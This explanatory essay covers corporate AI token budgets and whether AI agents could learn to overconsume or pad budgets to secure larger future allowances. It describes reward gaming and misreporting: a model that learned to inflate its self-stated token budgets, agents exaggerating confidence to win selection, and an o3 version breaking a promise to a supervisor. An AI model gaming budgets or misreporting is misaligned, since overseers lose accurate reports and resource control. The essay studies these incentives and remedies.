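Other companies also cut back. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Walmart capped the tokens employees could use on its internal AI agent, and that AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, another coding tool. Tesla told staff in June that it would limit their AI spending to $200 a week. Its software engineers had often been using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week, according to The Information. The limit excludes test versions of products from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which gives engineers who run short a reason to switch to them.

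In October, Accenture began paying $29 a month per person toward Claude from central funds and charging anything above that to projects. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture disputes that this is a firm limit and told Forbes that the figure illustrated one part of its funding approach (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*).

Salesforce's change of direction is the best documented. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) describes a memo that sets monthly limits for staff in sales, customer success and professional services. Employees can exceed their limit by up to 20 percent with a manager's approval. To spend up to three times the limit, they must make a case that the spending will pay off, and anything beyond that needs approval from the head of the organization and from finance. The limits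 mostly apply to different staff from the engineers who had faced a minimum in the spring. A spokesperson said Salesforce has no companywide individual budgets.

In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) found a similar variety when they talked to more than 50 companies for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last two rows of the table come from those conversations.

| Company | Reported allowance | What it depends on | To spend more |
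|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month per coding tool | Same for all employees | Permission, case by case |
| Tesla | $200 a week | Same for all employees | Sign-off |
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds | Same for all employees | Charge a project |
| Salesforce, three organizations | $100, $500 or $1,000 a month | Role | Up to three levels of approval |
| A cybersecurity company | $800 to $4,000 a month | Seniority | Conversation with a manager |
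| A large US airline | Share of a project's budget | Project's expected revenue | Not reported |

### Whether past use set the next allowance

A ratchet effect would require companies to base individual AI allowances on past use, and there is no documented case of this. The companies in the table set allowances by role, seniority or project revenue, or give a flat amount.

Suppose an employee has a monthly allowance of $500 and needs $300. If the company ranks staff by usage, wasting the other $200 immediately raises the employee's rank, whatever happens to next month's allowance. If the company moved each allowance halfway toward past use, an employee who spent only $300 would get $400 the next month. Wasting the $200 would keep the allowance at $500, but that would help only if the employee might later need more than $400. This ratchet would matter most to heavy users, who often need their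 whole allowance.

There is also no documented case of staff using up a company allowance just before it resets, as government offices do with expiring money. An employee has less to gain from doing so, because a pointless AI task produces nothing of lasting use, whereas an office can use furniture bought in September for years. An employee could run next month's work early, but few would need to, since most employees at many companies do not come close to their limits, according to Huang and colleagues.

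Employees who reach their limits have found ways to make their allowances last longer. At an aerospace manufacturer that capped spending at $250 a month, some heavy users ran out in four days. Employees at companies with a Microsoft 365 subscription can draft ideas in the standard Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count toward their limit, before turning to the tools that do. This gets around the rules, but it uses fewer metered tokens.

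Most of these limits are only a few months old, so a ratchet could still develop even though no cases have been documented. Exceptions could create one informally, because an employee who asks for a higher limit has to show a need for it, and heavy use last month is the easiest evidence to produce. Accenture has written that some of its environments receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits. A manager with that many requests might well approve the ones from people who already spend a lot. Annual team budgets carry the same risk, since last year's AI bill is an obvious starting point for the next budget.

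A company can avoid rewarding consumption for its own sake by checking what the tokens were used for. In an example from an Anthropic online course, a team at an invented company, Pluto, reaches its cap and asks for more. A review finds that the team has been using the most expensive model for routine summaries. Pluto switches the team to a cheaper default model and keeps the cap the same, and the next month the team does the same amount of work for less than the cap. Practitioners quoted by the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage technology spending, describe tying allowances to demonstrated productivity or requiring a justification for every increase. Employees may respond to such rules by exaggerating what the AI achieved.

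Salesforce reported in a memo that a team testing the limits was well under budget by the second month, with no drop in output. Employees who feared a ratchet would have had a reason to spend more. But this was a single team that knew it was in a trial, and the company was making the case for limits. Salesforce would create a ratchet if it now lowered the limits because the team needed less.

### How common the gaming was

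Nobody has published a measure of how many employees wasted tokens on purpose, or how much that waste cost. The accounts come from journalists, who relied mostly on leaked material and on employees who chose to talk. Gergely estimates that Meta's 60 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but perhaps little more than $100 million with a discount. At the rate Munis uses, $5 per million tokens, they would have cost about $300 million. All three figures include useful work as well as waste.

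Companies also had high AI bills for reasons unrelated to usage rankings. In leaked audio described in Cox's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (2026), an Accenture manager says that non-engineers were driving much of the company's token use. One big source was converting PDFs into presentation slides. *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a Bain consultant who sees many people use an expensive model for everything, including emails. These employees may not know or care what each task costs.

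Huang and colleagues think the headlines were overblown. They blame the cases at Meta and Uber on poor incentives and lax oversight that they did not find elsewhere. They also cite figures from Ramp, a business payments company, whose median customer spends $136 a year per employee on AI, while the top 1 percent spend almost $90,000. Tokenmaxxing on Meta's scale would have been impossible at most of these companies. But Huang and colleagues found some of their interviewees at an AI industry conference, and managers there may not have known that staff were wasting tokens, or may not have wanted to say so.

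Companies are in a better position to find out, because they have records of who used how many tokens and when, and at Meta people can also look up the prompts. A company that closed a leaderboard could take a random sample of tasks from before and after the closure and have someone judge how many served any purpose, without knowing which period each task came from. It could also check whether use rises just before allowances reset or managers review them. No company appears to have published such a check.

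## When an AI agent would gain by overconsuming

At Meta and Amazon, people decided to waste tokens and the agents carried out the tasks. An agent could also learn to waste tokens without being told to, if high use brought it a larger budget later. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model to make the actions behind high scores more likely. If wasteful attempts score higher, training favors waste, whether or not the model understands what a budget is or wants a larger one.

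An agent gains by overconsuming only if four conditions hold together:

- Its use now raises its budget later.
- A larger budget helps it score better.
- It can vary how much it uses.
- The later gain counts in whatever shapes its behavior, such as its training, a choice between rival agents or its own reasoning.

Agents can usually vary how many tokens they use. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's token use on the same task can differ more than tenfold between runs. Whether a larger budget helps depends on the work, since an agent that nearly always finishes with tokens to spare has little use for more.

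Budgets that follow an agent's own past use seem to be less common. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, the agent gets a fixed number of tokens for one task and a running count of what remains. *RCR-Router* (2025) comes closer to a ratchet. It describes a team of agents in which a small neural network sets each agent's budget every round, at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, based partly on the agent's recent use. The budget limits how much of the team's stored information the agent can read. But the network learns its own rule through training that rewards good results and penalizes token use, so it might well learn to cut the budget of an agent that uses a lot and achieves little.

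One commercial limit does rise with past spending. OpenAI automatically moves a customer to a higher usage tier once its total credit purchases reach a threshold, and higher tiers generally allow more use per minute. But the limit applies to the customer's whole organization and depends on its purchases, so an agent that wasted tokens would raise it only if the waste made the organization buy more credits.

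### When each task has its own reward

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens for Monday's task and needs only 6,000. The allocator sets each new budget halfway between the last budget and actual use (λ = 0.5). If the agent uses 6,000, Tuesday's budget falls to 8,000. If it also wastes the other 4,000, Tuesday's budget stays at 10,000. Tuesday's task needs 9,000, so the agent can complete it only if it wasted tokens on Monday.

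Training that rewards each task separately gives no credit for this. The wasted tokens did not change Monday's score, and Tuesday's success reinforces only what the agent did on Tuesday. *EPO* (2025) uses such a reward. The agent gets 1 or 0 at the end of a task, and every step of that task shares the result. Between tasks, δ is effectively zero, as it is for a manager who will run a different department next year.

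Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates two meanings of "episode" that are easy to confuse. The intuitive episode is any natural unit of work, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pushes a model to optimize results. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Basic policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, teach it to take the 1 point because they strengthen actions that earned points within the day, but not the previous day's choice to give the agent 10 points.

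The two kinds of episode can differ without anyone noticing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, and it may span several separate conversations. If developers score a week's tasks together, they reward Monday's waste along with Tuesday's success. A human grader can have a similar effect because, as Carlsmith points out, people can reward an action now for results they expect later. A grader who gives Monday's work extra marks for securing a good budget directly rewards the ratchet.

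### When the reward covers later budgets

Suppose the budget changes between the stages of one long task, and the agent's reward depends on the final result. The earlier formula for what a unit gets back from an extra dollar of spending, λδ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)), then applies with the training discount as δ. *EPO* does not discount within a task, so δ is 1 and, over enough stages, each wasted token adds a total of one token to later budgets.

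Real tasks end, so the gain from waste depends on how many stages remain, and waste in the last stage gains nothing. Suppose a task has four stages and a λ of 0.5. The first stage is easy and leaves 1,000 tokens spare, while the other three need every token they can get. If the agent wastes the 1,000, its second budget rises by 500. It uses those 500 too, so the third and fourth budgets each rise by 500. By wasting 1,000 tokens, the agent gains 1,500 that it can use. That is more than the formula gives, because the formula holds later use fixed.

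Developers can discourage this by including a penalty for token use in the reward. Suppose that 1,000 useful tokens add 2 percentage points to the chance of success, and that training deducts the equivalent of 1 point for every 1,000 tokens used. The agent loses 1 point for the wasted tokens, but the 1,500 later tokens add 3 points and incur a penalty of only 1.5, leaving a net gain of half a point. A penalty just above 1.2 points per 1,000 tokens would remove the gain from waste while still leaving useful tokens worth using. With ten later stages instead of three, the penalty would have to exceed about 1.7 points. It therefore becomes harder on longer tasks to find a penalty that stops the waste without also discouraging useful work.

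Developers already train language models on rewards that span several attempts, though not with budgets that ratchet. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model up to three attempts at each task, including puzzle games and simulated online shopping. The score for an action in the first attempt included rewards from later attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. The model learned to explore early and use what it found, and its success rate on three of the tasks was 11 to 19 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

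If its token budgets had followed use with a λ of 0.5, an extra token in the first attempt would have added 0.5 to the second budget and 0.25 to the third. At a discount factor of 0.6, those increases are worth 0.3 and 0.09 of a token, or 0.39 in total. The true value would be lower, because the attempts ended once the model succeeded, so a later budget mattered only after a failure. Still, a reward that trains a model to explore usefully could also train it to waste tokens, since both give up something now for a later gain. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trains across several episodes, but the model's 32,000-token context window keeps the horizon short.

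A more direct remedy is to shorten the period over which an agent's rewards count. *MONA* (2025) scores each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and leaves out later rewards. It proves that this training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning does. The next budget would be one of those later states. The overseer, however, has to recognize which early steps will prove useful, and must not approve of waste as a way to protect the budget.

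### When developers select whole agents

Developers also compare finished agents and keep the best. Suppose a company tries two equally capable versions of an agent, each with a starting budget of 10,000 tokens and a λ of 0.5. The first three tasks need 8,000 tokens each and the fourth needs 9,500. The frugal version uses only what it needs, so its budget falls to 9,000, 8,500 and then 8,250, and it fails the fourth task. The wasteful version uses 10,000 tokens on every task, so its budget stays at 10,000 and it completes all four.

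A company that compares success rates will keep the wasteful version, although no reward during training favored waste. Comparing tokens per success does not help in this example, because the frugal version used 10,750 (32,250 for three successes) and the wasteful one used 10,000. The company would have to test both versions with the same budgets to see that they are equally good.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed in experiments how selection can bring out an incentive that training had kept hidden. The "shift" in the title is a change that a learning program causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender alters what its readers like. In their terms, an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, revealed if the learner would pick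 up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does pick it up. An agent may therefore be harmless only because of how its developers trained it.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous choice and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

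In this test, an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point next round. Wasting tokens to keep a budget has the same structure when the waste slightly lowers the immediate reward, so "cooperation" here corresponds to the bad behavior. The discount factor was set to zero, which should lead the agent to defect, and with basic training it nearly always did.

The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents often learned to cooperate even though the discount factor was still zero, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that happened to cooperate started its next round in a better position and scored higher, so the program was more likely to copy it.

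Another method, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, sometimes failed the test without any selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last choice cooperates mainly after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects mainly after defecting, for −0.5. Its estimates can then make cooperation look as good as defection. An agent with a token budget could be misled in the same way. It would mostly waste tokens when earlier waste had already made its budget large, so high scores would seem to come from wasting. Rewarding each task separately is therefore not a complete safeguard.

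Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. It reduced cooperation almost to the level under basic training, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, where cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but had also increased the changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers.

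*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later listed context swapping as one of several ways to remove an unwanted incentive by changing the training environment. Its own method scores an agent as if the part of the environment that needs protecting had developed under some ordinary course of action. Developers could apply this to token budgets by scoring each agent with the budgets that normal use would have produced, so that wasting tokens would not improve its score.

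### When a deployed model reasons about its next budget

A deployed model might work out on its own that overconsuming is to its advantage. Suppose it keeps notes between tasks and learns from a company document that each month's token allowance is based on the previous month's use. If it has two million tokens left on the last day of the month and nothing urgent to do, it could infer that leaving them unused would reduce its next allowance.

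A model could have unselfish reasons to spend leftover tokens. If leaving them unused would shrink next month's allowance, the model might spend them so that it can keep doing its users' work well, as a conscientious department head might. But it could also leave the tokens unused because it treats waste as wrong, or tell its users that the rule penalizes saving. Its choice depends on the goals and habits it acquired in training, so the budget formula is not enough to predict it.

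*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models act on beliefs about what earns reward. The researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages about the grader, the program that scores the model's work. In one version the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in the other it rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

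The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model's beliefs about the grader came to affect its behavior much more during reinforcement learning.

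That is not yet a ratchet effect, which would require the model to care about later tasks as well. The grader in the documents rewarded the task at hand, and a model that cares only about its score on that task has no use for a bigger allowance next month.

The same method could test for a ratchet directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which budgets depend on past use and another on documents in which budgets are fixed, then compare how many tokens each uses on identical tasks. Stating the rule in the prompt would be simpler but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues avoided prompts partly because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test and act as the evaluator seems to want.

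### Allocators that learn from strategic users

An allocator may be a learning program too, and the units it learns from can mislead it. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this in online advertising, where a seller offers space to the same buyer thousands of times. The seller does not know what the space is worth to the buyer, so it tries different prices and observes which ones the buyer accepts. A standard learning program soon finds a good price if the buyer is honest, but if the buyer refuses every price above a cent, the program learns to charge a cent.

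The seller's loss depends on the buyer's patience, which Amin and colleagues measure by adding up the buyer's discount factors over all rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the sum never exceeds 10, while without discounting it equals the number of rounds. They prove that every pricing program's worst-case loss is at least proportional to this sum. Against a fully patient buyer, the seller's worst-case average loss per round therefore never shrinks to zero, however many rounds there are.

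A seller facing an impatient buyer can learn what the buyer will pay by lowering the price slowly. In the simplest proposed program, the price starts at its maximum and drops slightly after each refusal. For 10,000 rounds, the recommended drop is about 1 percent per refusal. A buyer that keeps refusing then loses more in missed purchases than it gains from the lower price.

The proofs concern prices, so they do not apply exactly to token budgets, but patience plays the same role. An allocator can safely learn from an agent whose training rewards each task alone, because that agent is as impatient as possible. The risk is much greater with an agent whose reward covers a long series of budgets without discounting.

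*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies an allocator that repeatedly assigns a scarce resource, such as computing time, to one of several agents. The allocator favors agents that report a high value for the resource and keeps an internal price that rises when the resource is running out too fast. A false report affects who gets the resource now and how much of it is used up, which in turn affects later prices.

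In simulations, small neural networks with a discount factor of 0.9 learned what to report by playing a 1,000-round game 1,000 times. With five agents, reports to a standard allocator ended up almost unrelated to how much the agents actually valued the resource. That allocator achieved 67.8 percent of the best possible total value, while a redesigned one achieved 85.0 percent. The redesigned allocator charged agents for what they received, held its internal price fixed for blocks of rounds, and occasionally offered the resource to a random agent at a random price, so that a false report risked an immediate loss.

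Charging probably explains most of that improvement, because the standard allocator gave the resource away and agents had a strong incentive to exaggerate. In another setting, Dai and colleagues tested charging without the other two measures, which protect later prices from manipulation. Charging alone achieved 92.6 percent of the best possible value, compared with 89.3 percent for the full redesign, although agents' reports were slightly less truthful.

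Agents in this system can also gain by using less now, because low use brings down later prices, whereas a ratchet rewards using more now. Engineers who borrow such a design therefore have to check whether their rule rewards low or high use.

### Other reasons for high token use

If an agent's token use doubles during training, the most ordinary explanation is that longer work earns more reward. If checking an answer or trying a second approach makes success more likely, training favors both, even when the agent will never receive another budget. If the reward doesn't penalize token use and unused tokens expire at the end of the task, even a tiny chance of catching a mistake justifies using thousands more tokens.

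Token use can also grow quickly for technical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues note that an agent's growing record of its own work makes every later step more expensive. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens per step and rereads the whole record each time, 20 steps take 210,000 tokens and 40 steps take 820,000. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes almost four times as many tokens, even if none are wasted.

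Industry totals are even weaker evidence about incentives. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. The paper attributes the growth to the spread of agents, which work in repeated loops of reasoning, tool use and correction. New users and new applications would raise the total even if every agent used fewer tokens per task.

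A ratchet effect should produce a more specific pattern. Given the same tasks and starting budget, an agent should use more tokens when its next budget is based on its current use than when its next budget is fixed. The difference should disappear in the last stage, when there is no later budget to protect. The extra tokens should also do nothing for the current task, but that alone would not show a ratchet effect, since agents also waste tokens through errors.

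### Which remedies carry over

Basing the budget on the task removes the agent's incentive to overconsume if the estimate of what the task needs does not depend on the agent's own use. This is difficult because estimates usually come from past runs. Ouyang and colleagues forecast a task's total use and revise the forecast during the run. When they replayed recorded runs, budgets based on these forecasts used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than a fixed budget, with the same share of runs completed. But the agents in the recorded runs could not respond to the budgeting rule. A live agent could gain by wasting tokens early if high early use raises the forecast and therefore the budget.

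An agent's budget can also be based on how much other agents use. Amin and colleagues note that buyers have no reason to mislead a seller whose prices depend only on earlier, different buyers. But the other AI agents may be copies of the same model, which tend to behave alike and so don't need to agree to overspend, as departments would. If all the copies waste tokens, they will have larger budgets, and their model may win when developers choose between models by overall results. The comparison group should therefore include different models, or people should set the benchmark from tasks whose needs they have checked.

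Some systems for sharing resources reward saving instead. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a shared pool in which an agent gains credits when others borrow what it has donated and loses credits when it borrows. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users earn "karma" by giving way when their need is low, and can bid it later when their need is urgent. Either system would make unused tokens valuable to an agent that plans far enough ahead. An agent whose training rewards each task separately would ignore the credits, just as it would ignore a larger future budget.

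A promise not to cut budgets after a saving also works differently for AI agents. The effects of training and selection depend on the rule the software actually applies, so developers can change the incentive without announcing anything. But a deployed model that reasons about its allowance acts on the rule it believes is in force. If its notes still describe the old rule, it might keep protecting its budget after the company has made everyone's allowance fixed.

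## Experiments on AI systems with token budgets

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether AI agents use more tokens when their later budgets depend on current use. Researchers have instead studied models that state their own budgets, agents that forecast their usage or work under a cap, and groups of agents that share a limited resource. Most of this work is more relevant to padding than to ratcheting, and in one case a model learned to pad.

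### A model that states its own budget

In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to first state how many tokens it would need to answer a math question, and then keep to that number. The model is in effect a unit that writes its own budget, and the training program fills the role of the allocator who evaluates it.

The model was first trained on correct solutions labeled with their real lengths, so that it learned the format. During the reinforcement learning that followed, an answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer was scored on whether it was correct and how its length compared with the stated budget. The table gives the scores for a stated budget of 1,000 tokens and a tolerated gap of 20 percent.

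| Length of the answer | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 800 tokens | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 800 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,200 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 1,200 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Correct answers score highest at the short end of the tolerated range, which encourages brevity, and wrong answers score highest at the long end, because more reasoning might have led to the right result. The program also subtracts 0.4 if the stated budget is above a cap. Even then, a correct answer scores at least 0.1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model never gains by sacrificing accuracy to meet its budget.

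#### How the reward led to padding

Suppose the model will answer a question correctly in 800 tokens. It scores 0.75 if it states a budget of 800 and 1 if it states 1,000, so the best budget is 25 percent above the real length. If the program tolerates a gap of 50 percent, the best budget is twice the real length. On questions that the model will probably get wrong, it does better by stating too small a budget.

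When Li and colleagues kept the tolerance loose throughout training, the model first learned to match its budget to the actual length of its output, then later began to inflate the budget. Nobody had told it to pad, and it had no use for the spare tokens, but the larger figure scored better. A truth-inducing pay scheme is meant to prevent this by making the honest figure the most profitable one.

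To fix this, they tightened the tolerance gradually during training, from 600 percent to 10 percent. At 10 percent, the best cushion is about 11 percent of the real length. Starting with a tight tolerance instead made the model cut its answers so short that it got more questions wrong.

#### What the cap does

The way Li and colleagues set the cap also limits padding. Before training, they had the original model answer every training question. The length of each correct answer became the cap for that question. If the answer was incorrect, they set no cap, because nobody knew how many tokens a correct answer would take.

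Suppose the original model solved a question in 900 tokens and the trained model can solve it in 800. With a tolerance of 20 percent, a stated budget of 1,000 would score 1 but lose 0.4 for exceeding the 900-token cap, leaving 0.6. An unpadded budget of 800 would score 0.75. Padding can add at most 0.25 to the score of a model that can predict the length of its answer, so the penalty always exceeds the gain. But the model could still state 900, which is within the cap, and score 0.94. If the original model had needed 2,000 tokens, the cap would not prevent a budget of 1,000. The cap therefore restrains padding most on questions that the original model answered efficiently, and has no effect on questions it got wrong.

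The cap creates no ratchet because it never changes. If the model learns to solve a question in 800 tokens, its cap for that question stays at 900, so it loses nothing by being brief. If the developers instead recalculated the caps from the latest model after each round of training, the cap would fall to 800, and the model would lose 0.4 if it later stated 850 to allow for a longer attempt. Short answers would then make later rounds harder, just as a department's savings can shrink its next budget. Training that scores each answer separately would still not directly reward the model for preventing this.

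Fixed caps also go out of date, because as the model improves, more of them are far above the number of tokens it needs and limit it less. Li and colleagues could tolerate this because training ran for only three passes through the questions. A company that runs an agent for years would be under more pressure to update its caps, and would have to decide whose token use to base them on.

#### Results

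Li and colleagues tested the model on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH500) and the 2025 AIME, a difficult contest for high-school students. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

| Version of the model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| Trained with the full reward | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |
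| Trained without the cap penalty | 82.9%, 2,151 | 78.0%, 3,109 | 15.6%, 4,672 |
| Trained only on format and correctness | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
| Full reward, tolerance fixed at 20% | 79.9%, 709 | 73.1%, 1,016 | 10.0%, 1,546 |

With the full reward, answers were 61 percent shorter on average, and accuracy rose on two of the three tests. A larger version of the model shortened its answers by about half and became slightly more accurate on all three.

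Removing the penalty made answers 75 percent longer on GSM8K, 34 percent longer on MATH500 and 9 percent longer on the AIME. This fits the way the caps work, since the original model got most of the easier questions right and most AIME-level questions would have had no cap. The drop in AIME accuracy is less informative because it amounts to five answers out of 90. The percentages measure the length of answers rather than stated budgets, so they don't show how much the penalty reduced padding.

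On GSM8K, training shortened the model's answers just as much when the reward ignored budgets. The budget rules mattered more on harder questions. Li and colleagues examined GSM8K questions that the original and trained models both answered correctly, but where the trained model's answer was at least 30 percent shorter. On these questions, 96 percent of the reduction came from dropping filler such as "Let me check". Many of the tokens the original model used were therefore slack, in the sense of resources beyond what the task requires, even though no budget request was involved.

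### Forecasts with nothing at stake

Agents that work on software use far more tokens than models that answer math questions, and they are bad at predicting how many they will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released in 2025 on 500 real software problems. In separate runs, each model could inspect the code and run tests, but instead of fixing the problem, it had to estimate how many tokens the fix would take.

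The models' forecasts correlated only weakly with actual token use, with a best correlation of 0.39. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially how much text it would have to read. The forecasts barely rose even on tasks that required reading millions of tokens.

The prompt contained a worked example with a total of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the forecasts. Bai and colleagues removed the example and repeated the exercise with the two models that could still follow the instructions, and both underestimated by even more.

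Some of the error was unavoidable, because when the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The expensive runs often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, and they succeeded no more often than mid-cost runs. Models also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, perhaps because they didn't detect when to stop.

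The forecasts are weak evidence about how agents would behave if they had to ask for a budget, even though underestimating looks like the opposite of padding. The prompt did not connect the forecast to a budget, a reward or a penalty, so an agent that would pad a real request had no reason to pad its forecast and would have given the same answer as an agent that never pads. Similarly, a department head who gives a researcher an honest guess about next year's costs might still send the finance office a higher one.

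Poor forecasting could also hide padding. Suppose an agent will need 2 million tokens, expects to need 1 million and asks for 1.2 million. It has padded its request by 200,000 tokens and will still run out. An allocator who compares requests only with later spending would think the agent had asked for too little. To detect the padding, the allocator would need to check whether the request was higher than a forecast the same agent made when its answer didn't affect its budget.

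### Telling an agent its budget

A model can respond to a budget rule only if information about budgets affects what it does. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information affects agents' actions, using 5,835 runs. The agents repaired short, faulty programs and learned after each attempt how many hidden tests the program had passed.

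The main comparison used 136 tasks, with four runs of each task in every condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. One group of capped agents didn't know about the cap, a second read a sentence stating the budget, and a third read a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task was one item in a batch of evaluations. The neutral sentence served as a placebo, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change what a model does.

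| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points but cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. Most of that reduction came from ending hopeless runs early. Without the cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

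Compared with saying nothing, stating the token cap raised the share of solved tasks by 4.4 points, and a neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The difference between stating the cap and the placebo was −2.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A running count of the remaining tokens, an instruction to plan the work, and a warning that the run would end when the budget ran out did not help either.

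If an agent ignores its current budget, it seems unlikely to waste tokens to protect the next one. However, these agents had little opportunity to use the information. Each attempt was a complete program, and two attempts left almost nothing to save or reallocate. The main model was a compressed open one with 30 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A smaller second model solved nothing under a cap. Each budget also covered a single task, so the agents had no later budget to protect.

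#### Budgets that cover several steps

Agents have more room to plan when one budget covers several tasks, but many manage the budget badly. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models a set of problems to solve with a shared budget. When the budget was tight, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used the tokens on other problems. They often kept to the same plan after receiving feedback from their tools. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens before submitting their work. Some did much better without the limit, so their failure to track their token use had hurt their results.

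Training can teach a program to save. *SeqRoute* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a router, a program that decides at each step whether to use a small, cheap model or a large, expensive one. A single budget covered the whole session. The router learned to choose the large model more often when it had more money left, and after five decisions it still had 41.6 percent of its budget. A version trained only to imitate recorded choices hardly reacted to the budget and spent it sooner.

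Because the total budget was fixed, spending early left the router with less for later steps, whereas under a ratchet it could increase the router's later budget.

### Reports that decide who gets resources

A system with several AI agents may have to decide which of them should get more computing time or attention. One method is to ask each agent how confident it is in its work and choose the most confident, but agents can then benefit from exaggerating their confidence.

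*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much LLM agents exaggerate their confidence. Six agents each proposed a source for a web search and estimated how likely it was to be relevant. The researchers then kept the sources fixed and asked for the estimates again under different reward rules. When the two agents with the highest estimates would be selected, and agents were rewarded only for being selected, reported confidence was an average of 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than under a neutral request. Of the eligible agents, 95.8 percent crossed the cutoff for selection.

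The researchers then added an accuracy score based on the same idea as truth-inducing pay. Average exaggeration fell to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

The score failed because it penalized small lies very little. An agent might believe that its source has a 60 percent chance of being relevant but need to say 70 percent to be selected. Exaggerating by 0.1 lowers its expected score by 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If being selected is worth 0.1, the agent gains ten times as much from the lie as it loses. Laffont and Tirole's regulator could not prevent small lies for much the same reason.

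Zhou and colleagues nearly eliminated the exaggeration by subtracting the value of being selected from each selected agent's payoff, leaving only the accuracy score. In this part of the experiment, the agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With the accuracy score but no subtraction, 75.3 percent of agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1 percent after the subtraction. A version that also subtracted the loss agents caused others reduced this to 0.8 percent.

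Under the accuracy score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the tool than without it. The two parts of the experiment differed in other ways, but the result suggests that agents may exploit a flawed payoff rule more as they get better at calculating. Rules that work on today's agents could therefore fail on more capable ones.

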